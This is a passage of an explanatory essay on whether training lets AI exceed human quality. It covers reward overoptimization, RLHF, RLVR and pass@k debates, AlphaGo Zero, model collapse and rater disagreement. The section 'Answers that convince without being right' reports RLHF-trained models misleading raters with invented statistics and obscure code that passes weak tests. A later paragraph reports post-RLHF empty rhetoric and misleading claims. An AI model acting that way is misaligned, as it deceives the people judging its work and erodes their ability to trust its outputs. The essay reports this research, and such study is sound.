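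Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit the raters' comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4 as the judge. Discouraging longer answers did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the gain can be no more than

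σ√(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

Here σ is the spread of quality among possible answers, *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the chance that an answer suits a given prompt. Raters who make *M* comparisons see at most 2*M* answers, and on average no more than 2*pM* suit the prompt. In this setting the system has no information about the quality of any other answer, so it can do no better than choose the best one that raters saw. The best of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 above.

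When comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling the gain therefore requires raising their number to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Real reward models generalise to some extent to answers outside their training data, which the theory rules out. Even so, the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fitted the gain very well when Aouad and colleagues tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons. A developer with few comparisons should also stop optimising sooner, because increasing *K* beyond that logarithm brings no further gain and may do harm.

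In both studies, the large model that stood in for the raters was right by definition. The studies therefore show how training on judgements can fail even if the judges never make a mistake.

### Answers that convince without being right

People make mistakes when they judge a model's work, and training can lead the model to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave a small language model questions about long passages, each with two possible answers, and had it choose one and argue for it. A second model wrote short programs. People judged the work of both models from before and after RLHF. For the questions, 35 people hired online had three minutes per answer. For the programs, ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes per program and could run it.

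After the training, the models' work was hardly more likely to be correct, but people approved of it more often because they accepted wrong work more often.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work approved before | Wrong work approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
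| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the first training signal, the raters ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers. They would have done better by tossing a coin.

The more wrong answers raters approve, the less their approval shows that an answer is right. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and raters approve 80% of those. If they also approve 41% of the wrong answers, 66% of approved answers are right. If they approve 65% of the wrong answers, that falls to 55%, little better than the 50% for all the model's answers.

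The raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tried slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy. Nobody had told either model to mislead people, but after training the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programming model produced tangled code that people found hard to read, so they relied on running a few tests of their own, all of which wrong programs often passed.

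Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about RLHF in general. First, no large set of human ratings existed for programs, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They had noticed that people mostly check code with simple tests, and this reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other. Second, the raters worked under time limits, and experts with a whole day might have caught many of the errors. But when Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correct work, the models improved and misled people far less. This suggests that the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself.

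*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found related problems by comparing a model's answers before and after RLHF. Afterwards, more than 80% of its answers got the top rating, but on a test about advice to shoppers the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims, and true but misleading statements.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked people to compare texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test, Wu corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be corrupted to halve the strength of the reward signal, which suggests that occasional mistakes do limited harm. But the usual measure of a reward model's accuracy hardly changed, so a developer might not notice the damage. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues,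 2026) goes further and argues that many ratings express no real preference, which is a different problem from raters disagreeing because their real preferences differ.

The raters' limit is not fixed. Developers can give raters more time, a second model that points out flaws, or a verifier, which checks an answer without human judgement. But Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tested such aids on errors that a model had learned to hide.

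### Learning more than the raters know

A system may also do better than its raters' judgements because it already knows more than the raters do. Suppose a fluent French speaker has a teacher who has studied the language for only two years and makes some mistakes when marking her exercises. The student soon realises from the marks that the teacher wants correct French, and she already knows how to write it better than the teacher does.

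Burns and colleagues at OpenAI called this weak-to-strong generalisation and tested it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People can't yet play the teacher of a system far more able than themselves in every way, so a small language model took that part. The researchers trained it on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

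PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%. A student that only matched its teacher's accuracy would have a PGR of zero.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% with an extra training term that favoured its own confident answers over the teacher's labels. But students trained in the ordinary way recovered only about 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people would prefer, as a reward model must. This exception is a problem because reward models are what developers would want weak raters to be able to train.

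The method depends on the teacher's mistakes being hard to predict. If the French teacher marks at random when she is tired, the student can ignore the errors. If she always marks the subjunctive wrong, a student who wants good marks will learn to get it wrong too. People's mistakes may be more like the second kind, and a large model can learn them from the great deal of human text it has read. Burns and colleagues also point out that their strong models had probably seen people perform similar tasks in that text. A skill that no person has would be harder to bring out this way.

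### Skills that people measure by being affected

For some skills, people can supply an accurate score without judging quality. A comedian can count laughs, and a charity can count donations. The audience doesn't have to know why a joke works or be able to tell a better one.

Persuasion is a skill of this kind. In 2023 Cunningham looked at six papers that compared persuasive writing by people and by language models. The models did fairly well in all six, but none of the papers clearly showed that they were better than people. By June 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) had reported that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

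This is evidence against a human ceiling at the level of the best individual, or at least of the experts in the study. It doesn't contradict Silver and Sutton, because their ceiling applies when an expert judges a proposal before anyone has tried it, and a donation is a result of trying it. The only human limit on a score based on donations is how far people can be persuaded, and the best human persuaders may fall well short of that.

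However, a more persuasive AI may not be right more often. An AI that can persuade strangers to give away money can presumably also persuade a rater to approve a wrong answer, as the small models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did in three minutes.

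## Learning from results that can be checked

When a program can check an answer, no person has to judge it. A proof checker checks each line of a proof, a test suite runs code, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Developers can use verifiers like these to train a system on its own successes. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common version has four steps.

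1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, say eight, sampled so that they differ.
2. The verifier gives each attempt 1 point if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The software adjusts the model to make the attempts with positive scores more probable and the others less probable, then moves on to the next problems.

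Dwarkesh Podcast describes this as a way of making data. The developer uses computing power to find good attempts by the model, then trains it to predict them, much as it learned to predict web pages. The model still learns to match examples, but they are now selected from its own attempts, and any improvement comes from that selection, as it does with filtered text.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every score is zero after the subtraction, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The model therefore has to succeed sometimes before training can make it succeed more often. In the example of the safe with two dials, a robot that copies Ann's or Ben's whole attempts never opens the safe, so a verifier has no success to reward. A robot that chooses separately for each dial opens it a quarter of the time, and training could raise that to every time. Much of the dispute about verifier training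 is over which of these robots a language model resembles.

### AlphaGo with and without human games

The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol started by learning from thousands of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and knew only the rules. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program that uses those suggestions to look ahead and choose a better move. The system plays whole games against itself this way, and the network then learns to predict the chosen moves and the eventual winner. This makes the next round of searching stronger.

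The network also learns by imitation, but it imitates a player slightly better than itself and uses the result of each game to correct its estimates.

| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

Ke Jie, the best human player at the time, had a rating of about 3,700, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had beaten Lee by 100 games to 0. After 40 days, it beat Master by 89 games to 11. Its Elo rating was 327 points higher than Master's, and a difference of that size predicts about 87 wins in 100, close to the 89 it won.

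Programs that began by learning from human games had already surpassed the best human players, so starting with human data did not keep them at a human level. It is harder to tell from the table whether human data held them back, because AlphaGo Zero also had a simpler and better design. But DeepMind also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero on human games, and that version learned faster at first but ended up weaker. Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* quotes the researchers' conclusion that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play". *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the same approach, given only the rules, also reached a superhuman level in chess and shogi.

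A learner can also follow an expert only for as long as that helps. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a system that watches an expert while practising the task itself. It keeps comparing its own results with the quality of the expert's guidance, and relies on its own experience when that looks better. It scored up to 130% higher than a standard learner without an expert to watch.

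In Go, one player wins even when both play badly, so a program that plays at random gets useful information from its first game. Most tasks don't work this way; a program that writes at random, for example, will almost never prove a theorem. This is why language models need human text, or something like it, before a verifier can help them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a verifier could improve a language model without human demonstrations of reasoning. It produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3, with rules that checked its answers and their format. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) says that DeepSeek avoided the kind of reward model trained on raters' judgments because a language model can learn to exploit it.

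*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts how the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking its most common answer to each problem gave a score of 86.7%. During training, the model began to write longer solutions, check its steps and sometimes rethink a problem, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

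DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that a later model, R1, beat the average score of the people who took the AIME. That is the lowest of Cunningham's four standards, although people who enter mathematics competitions are better at mathematics than most people.

R1-Zero started from a base model trained on an enormous amount of human text, so the parallel with AlphaGo Zero that its name suggests is inexact. That text must have included many worked solutions, and probably many passages in which someone notices a mistake and starts again. The jump from 15.6% to 71.0% could mean that R1-Zero had learned to solve new kinds of problem, or that it had become better at using what it already had.

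### One attempt or many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these explanations apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@*k*, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of solving it in *k* attempts is

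1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training with a verifier, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Training appears to have made the model four times as good when single attempts are compared, but to have halved its ability when 256 attempts are compared.

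Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The trained models' solutions also tended to be ones to which the base model already assigned a high probability. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they tested made existing solutions more likely but added no new kinds of reasoning.

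They found one method that did expand what a small model could solve, which was ordinary imitation training on solutions written by a stronger model. The trained model did better than its base model however many attempts each was allowed.

Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the limit they describe is not the human ceiling. For an exact imitator, 256 attempts are like answers from 256 randomly chosen sources, and pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of those answers is right. A model that could match that score in a single attempt would be close to the best person on each question, a level that no individual can beat. The verifier makes this possible in principle by identifying which answers to trust during training. With one attempt, the models that Yue and colleagues trained still scored more than 40 percentage points below their base model with 256 attempts.

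Several replies dispute the measure because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once in hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right, and finds that the trained models then outperform the base models at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. They also found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Luck may therefore explain part of the result in mathematics, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

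A better reply is that the totals hide gains as well as losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training made a model able to solve some problems that its base model had failed 256 times in a row, but unable to solve some that the base model could. Some of the gains may be illusory, since a model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row 60% of the time. However, when the researchers restricted training to the hardest problems, the trained model solved more problems on difficult tests in 256 attempts than the base model did, which is harder to attribute to luck.

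Models lose the ability to solve some problems because they rarely succeed on them during training. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, so the problem seldom contributes to training. Meanwhile, training on easier problems makes other approaches more probable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a method that protects rarely solved problems during training, and most of the method's advantage came from the model still being able to solve them.

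### What training adds to released models

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares twenty publicly released models with the models they were trained from, using eight attempts per problem. Yang divides each change in single-attempt score into three parts. Finishing means answering before the model reaches its token limit. Reliability means being right more often when it does finish. Reach is the gain from problems that the original model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the corresponding loss on problems that the trained model got wrong all eight times.

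Under tight token limits, the trained models did better mostly because they finished more of their answers. Yang picked out problems on which the trained models finished more often and scored higher than the original models with about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models got 68% of these problems right and the original models got 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the original models got 80%. When the original models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain from training was in reliability.

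Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of those successes held up on resampling or a closer reading. This is strong evidence that most of the reported gains came from using existing knowledge better. But it covers only models with at most 32 billion parameters, and all twenty started from models that could already reason at length, so the abilities that are easiest to gain may have been in place before the training began.

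The amount of training also matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short training had mostly taught the model to lay out its answers properly. But when the researchers trained it for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, even under lenient marking that ignored layout.

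Studies of the models' internal workings disagree in much the same way. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training on arithmetic changed what a model wrote but not how it represented its errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training and clearly present at the end.

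### When success is too rare to find

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied the question in a text game where they controlled everything the models had seen. In one of its puzzles, a player has to open a chest with a key or a hammer. The key normally works, but fails one time in five by bad luck. On a few chests the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If 5% of locks have changed, the chance that a particular lock has changed after *k* failures of the key is

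0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*)

This is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. The best policy is to try the key twice and then use the hammer.

The researchers first trained small models to imitate nine million games by a scripted player, who switched tools with exactly these probabilities. The models did almost the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Verifier training changed those figures to 10% and 77%, which are both improvements, so the models became better than the player they had imitated. Sampling at a low temperature would have had a similar effect.

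The researchers then made switching rarer in the games that the models imitated. When the player chose the hammer in one of 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten training runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When the player chose it in one of 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned to switch, and training made the models even less likely to try the hammer. But at one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch when given four to eight times as much training.

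Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict these results before training started. For each group of *N* attempts, they calculated the chance that at least one would switch and win, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, the formula for pass@*N*. They added up these chances over the whole run to get the expected number of successful groups. One run in ten learned to switch when this total was 10, half did when it was about 35, and nine in ten did when it was 80. For a switch ten times rarer still, they estimate that half the runs would succeed with about 40 times the original amount of training.

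An ability that verifier training seems unable to add may therefore just be too rare for the amount of training used. The principle probably carries over to large language models, but the figure of 35 won't, because the models tested were tiny and the trick was simple. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work with a similar conclusion, that in many cases the method works only if the base model already gives good answers a reasonable probability.

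Making a model more reliable can also make it more capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. If a solution has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the solution about once in 70,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. The model has learned no new step, but a user would see a new ability, because it can now solve a problem that it would almost never have solved before.

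However, a model that can do each step of a task may still not learn to combine them. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on tasks that combined simple operations. Some versions could do every operation reliably but failed to learn the combinations because they never produced a complete solution by chance. A modest number of worked examples gave them some chance of success, and verifier training then improved them greatly. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that the hardest problems give a model nothing to learn from, and claims that a suitable curriculum can extend what it can solve.

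*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) says that the debate puts too much weight on reinforcement learning itself. If a system only makes its existing answers more or less probable, training mostly brings out what was already there. If it also searches, uses tools or gets new information from its surroundings, it can find things it would not otherwise have produced. AlphaGo Zero had a search program, unlike most of the language models in these experiments.

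### Mathematics in 2026

The experiments on pass@*k* mostly used small, open models. The strongest systems of 2026 give a better idea of what is possible, although their results do not show how much verifier training contributed.

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original math problems, and its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5% of Tier 4. Epoch later found many errors in the collection and published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that version in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't explain most of the rise.

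The problems have known answers, so someone was able to solve each one. But they come from many branches of mathematics, and probably no single mathematician could solve nearly all of them. So Astra probably does better on this test than any individual would, and almost as well as if the best person for each question had answered it.

Open problems are a harder test because nobody has written down the answers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, and anyone can run that check. A mathematician still has to confirm that the Lean statement means what the manuscript claims and decide whether the result is interesting.

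The other manuscripts have no such guarantee. OpenAI says that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026). The collection includes a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, among the most famous open problems in mathematics, and specialists will want to read that proof themselves.

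A correct proof of an open problem does not appear in any of the model's sources. The base model might have found some of these proofs in a million attempts. That would matter to Yue and colleagues' question about what training adds, but it would not support the idea of a human ceiling, because a base model that can find a new proof has also gone beyond its sources.

### Work that no program can mark

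Mathematics is unusually easy to check, and two critics doubt that success there will carry over to most other work. Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in June 2026 that developers still need human data even when they have verifiers. A model needs some chance of success before it can learn from a verifier, so developers have to supply huge numbers of expert examples in every field where they want it to be competent. Even then, the model may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

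Patel also points out that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival company can copy what a model has learned by asking it questions and training on the answers, but this doesn't reveal the engineering inside the model. He reasons that catching up would be harder if engineering were the main source of progress.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, argued in July that most work is "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. A proof checker can mark a proof that nobody has thought of before, but a recording of how a good consultant handled a client doesn't show whether another approach would have worked better or lost the client. Ho adds that even recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol succeed at only about 30% of complex analyses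 in bioinformatics. He has a commercial interest in the argument, because he is starting a business that will sell training data.

Qu's experiment supports Patel's point, since her models needed worked examples before a verifier could help them. But needing human data to start does not limit how good a system can become. AlphaGo needed human games and then beat the best human players. Patel thinks slow learning may matter little commercially for common office tasks, because a company can train a model once and use it in billions of conversations. His argument is mainly about cost and unusual tasks that no one has prepared the model for.

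Ho's argument counts more against the idea that verifiers can lift AI past human quality in general. Without a verifier, a developer has to go back to demonstrations or raters, with their limits. Much of the work without a verifier eventually produces a result, but it may come too late or cost too much. For example, a clinical trial checks whether a drug works, but nobody can run eight trials for each of thousands of candidate drugs.

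Verifier training could still help with such work if the skills carry over from tasks that a program can check, and there is some evidence that they do. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to that tool on those obstacles rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after a failure. Yang's twenty models were trained mainly on mathematics. Sixteen of them started from models that nearly always finished their physics problems within the training limit, and all sixteen became more reliable at physics. Physics made up 1% or less of the verifier training for most of these models.

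Physics problems also have answers that a program can check, though, so this is evidence of transfer between two checkable subjects. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on checked answers made it much better at mathematics, but its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added demonstrations of clear reasoning, and then about 200,000 examples of tasks other than reasoning, partly to improve its writing.

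The Decoder also reports that Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, thinks recent models keep improving at programming and complex mathematics while their language and simple logic stagnate or get worse. He is only about 40% confident in this view. It is difficult to test because people have to judge work that no program can mark, and the experiments with misled raters showed that people may approve of an answer for bad reasons. So far, there is good evidence for transfer within subjects that have verifiers, but little evidence for it in other subjects.

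### Models that learn from their own output

A model that trains on its own unchecked output can get steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment at Rice University in which each image generator was trained on images from the previous one. Human faces produced by later generators had crosshatch patterns. A team at the University of Cambridge used a mathematical model to argue that language models face a similar problem as more of the text on the web comes from other models.

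Part of the cause is chance. Suppose the first model answers the question about Australia's capital with Canberra 60% of the time, Sydney 30% and Melbourne 10%. The second model learns from 100 of those answers and matches their frequencies exactly. If only six of them are Melbourne, the second model will answer Melbourne 6% of the time, and the third model will learn from the second model's answers. A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If it is absent, the next model will never produce it, so later models can't learn it.

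Two answers from the same model initially have a 54% chance of differing. That chance shrinks by an average of 1% of its value per generation, so it is about 20% after a hundred generations. Eventually only one city is left, with a 60% chance that it is Canberra, 30% that it is Sydney and 10% that it is Melbourne. If many people ran the experiment, the average accuracy of their final models would still be 60%, but each model would be always right or always wrong.

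Real models also make errors in learning, and the next generation learns those errors from its training data. The crosshatch presumably came from such errors, since no real face has one.

An imperfect filter can still raise accuracy over several generations. The filter that kept 80% of right passages and 20% of wrong ones raised the share of right passages from 60% to 86%. Using it again on the next two generations raises that share to 96% and then 99%, ignoring chance. But a consistent blind spot limits the improvement. If the filter always removes Melbourne but accepts Sydney as readily as Canberra, accuracy rises to 67% and no further.

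Filtering answers only for correctness does not preserve variety among the correct ones, so a model can still lose unusual methods that work. The drop in pass@256 during verifier training looks like a mild case of this.

Keeping human data in the mix also helps, because it restores answers that the model loses by chance. Suppose half of each generation's training data is the original human text, and Melbourne has disappeared from the model's answers. Melbourne will still make up 5% of the next training set and, on average, 7.5% of the one after that. The human text restores wrong answers like this one as well as right ones, so it prevents collapse without making the model any more accurate than its sources.

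Training a model on text written by another model is not harmful in itself. Communications of the ACM gives the example of Phi-1, a small Microsoft model for programming that learned partly from textbook passages written by GPT-3.5. It outperformed models ten times its size, with one exception. However, GPT-3.5 is a different and larger model. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer example of a model learning from itself, because it learned only from games it played against itself, 4.9 million of them in the first three days. The rules of Go determined who won each game.

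## Disagreement about what counts as better

People disagree about which of two poems is better, and no verifier can settle the question the way the rules of Go settle who won a game. The claim that AI cannot surpass human quality assumes that quality has a single scale, and this kind of disagreement is the main reason to doubt that assumption.

### Mistakes, different tasks and different values

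Two people can judge the same output differently because one made a mistake, they understood the task differently, or they value different things. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, draw nearly the same distinction for raters who label AI answers as safe or unsafe. They say mistakes call for better training and checks, an unclear task calls for clearer instructions, and different values call for a discussion about how to accommodate them.

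Suppose raters compare two translations of "Il pleut des cordes", French for "it's raining hard". One is "It's raining cats and dogs" and the other is the literal "It's raining ropes". Three raters choose the literal one. Karim doesn't know the idiom and thinks the sentence is about ropes. Julia thinks the translation is for students, who need to see what each word means. Tess knows it is for a novel, and she wants English readers to notice that the characters are speaking French. Their votes look the same in the data, but Karim would change his if someone explained the idiom, Julia would change hers if someone told her who the readers were, and Tess would keep hers.

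Doctors can disagree about a medical answer in the same ways. Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a headache to take ibuprofen and rest. One doctor approves only because she overlooked the patient's stomach ulcer. Another objects because the question didn't include an age and he assumed the patient was a baby. Two more agree on the facts, but only one would send the patient to hospital to rule out a one-in-a-thousand danger.

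Values probably matter more when raters judge a poem. A rater can still miss that the user asked for a sonnet, or assume that a birthday poem is for a child when it is for a grandmother. But two raters who have noticed everything and agree on the poem's purpose may disagree because one loves rhyme and the other finds it tiresome.

Averaging raters' judgments should remove only mistakes, and it can remove them only if most raters don't share them. If raters understood the task differently, the average mixes answers to different questions. If they value different things, a majority vote shows only which group is larger.

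It isn't always clear whether raters disagree because the instructions are vague or because their values differ. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI's answers should encourage freedom and equality. The rule is vague, and clarifying it means deciding whose idea of freedom to use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts misunderstood instructions as errors. That seems right when a rater skimmed clear instructions, but not when two careful people could read the instructions differently.

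### Disagreement that more ratings do not remove

Developers have usually treated disagreement among raters as noise and kept the majority's answer. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) was an early challenge to this practice, questioning the assumption that each item has one true label. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), Aroyo and Welty showed that disagreement also comes from ambiguous material, incomplete guidelines and differences between raters.

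Measuring how much disagreement is noise requires many ratings of the same thing. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) asked 50 people to rate each of 500 pairs of short texts, using a sliding bar to show how likely the second text was to be true if the first was. For one pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully. After removing careless raters and pairs with too few usable answers, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

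If disagreement is only noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single cluster around the true answer. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings of each pair and fitted the rest with both a single bell curve and a mixture of as many bell curves as seemed necessary. For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the total weight. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the ten remaining ratings better. The second cluster therefore reflected a stable difference in how people read those pairs, and collecting more ratings would not have removed it.

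More context did not reduce disagreement either. In a further experiment, the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 when people compared single words to 0.41 when they saw whole sentences and 0.56 when they saw a paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat this result as exploratory, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge. In one case, people mostly agreed that boating neither implies nor rules out picnicking. But after reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it did rule out picnicking, and a smaller group did not.

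Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed more about chatbots' answers when the question was unclear, but hardly more when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself. Their study covered 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each about whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. When the question lacked information or was ambiguously worded, they disagreed in 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no such uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, the figure was 13.4%, presumably because doctors can agree that an answer should say when something isn't known.

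These results are compatible because adding text is different from supplying a missing fact. A doctor who knows a patient's age doesn't have to guess, but readers who are given a paragraph about a canal have more to interpret. Even so, the categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether the physicians disagreed.

Some of the remaining disagreement may be chance. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time on four language tasks. If random lapses make one person's yes-or-no answers to the same question differ 25% of the time, two people with identical views and the same lapse rate will also disagree 25% of the time. So a disagreement rate of 22.5% doesn't in itself show that doctors value different things. No physician judged the same case twice, so the medical data cannot show how much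 of the disagreement was chance.

The ratings that developers use to train chatbots are more revealing, because researchers have examined the reasons for disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two collections of rated pairs of answers, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out cases where nobody had a strong preference, the raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read a sample of these disagreements and classified the causes. The most common, apart from disputes about safety and refusals, were these:

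| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

The percentages overlap because one disagreement can have several causes. In one disagreement over aesthetic taste, raters preferred different sets of nonsense words when comparing responses to a request for a bean recipe in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Disagreements over length are harder to classify, because someone who prefers a short answer may like brevity or may have imagined a user in a hurry. Classifying the causes was partly a matter of judgement, and the researchers' agreement with one another was just under 0.6, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

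When a request is unclear, a chatbot can ask what the user wants. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the language models developers use as automatic judges tend to give lower scores to answers that do this.

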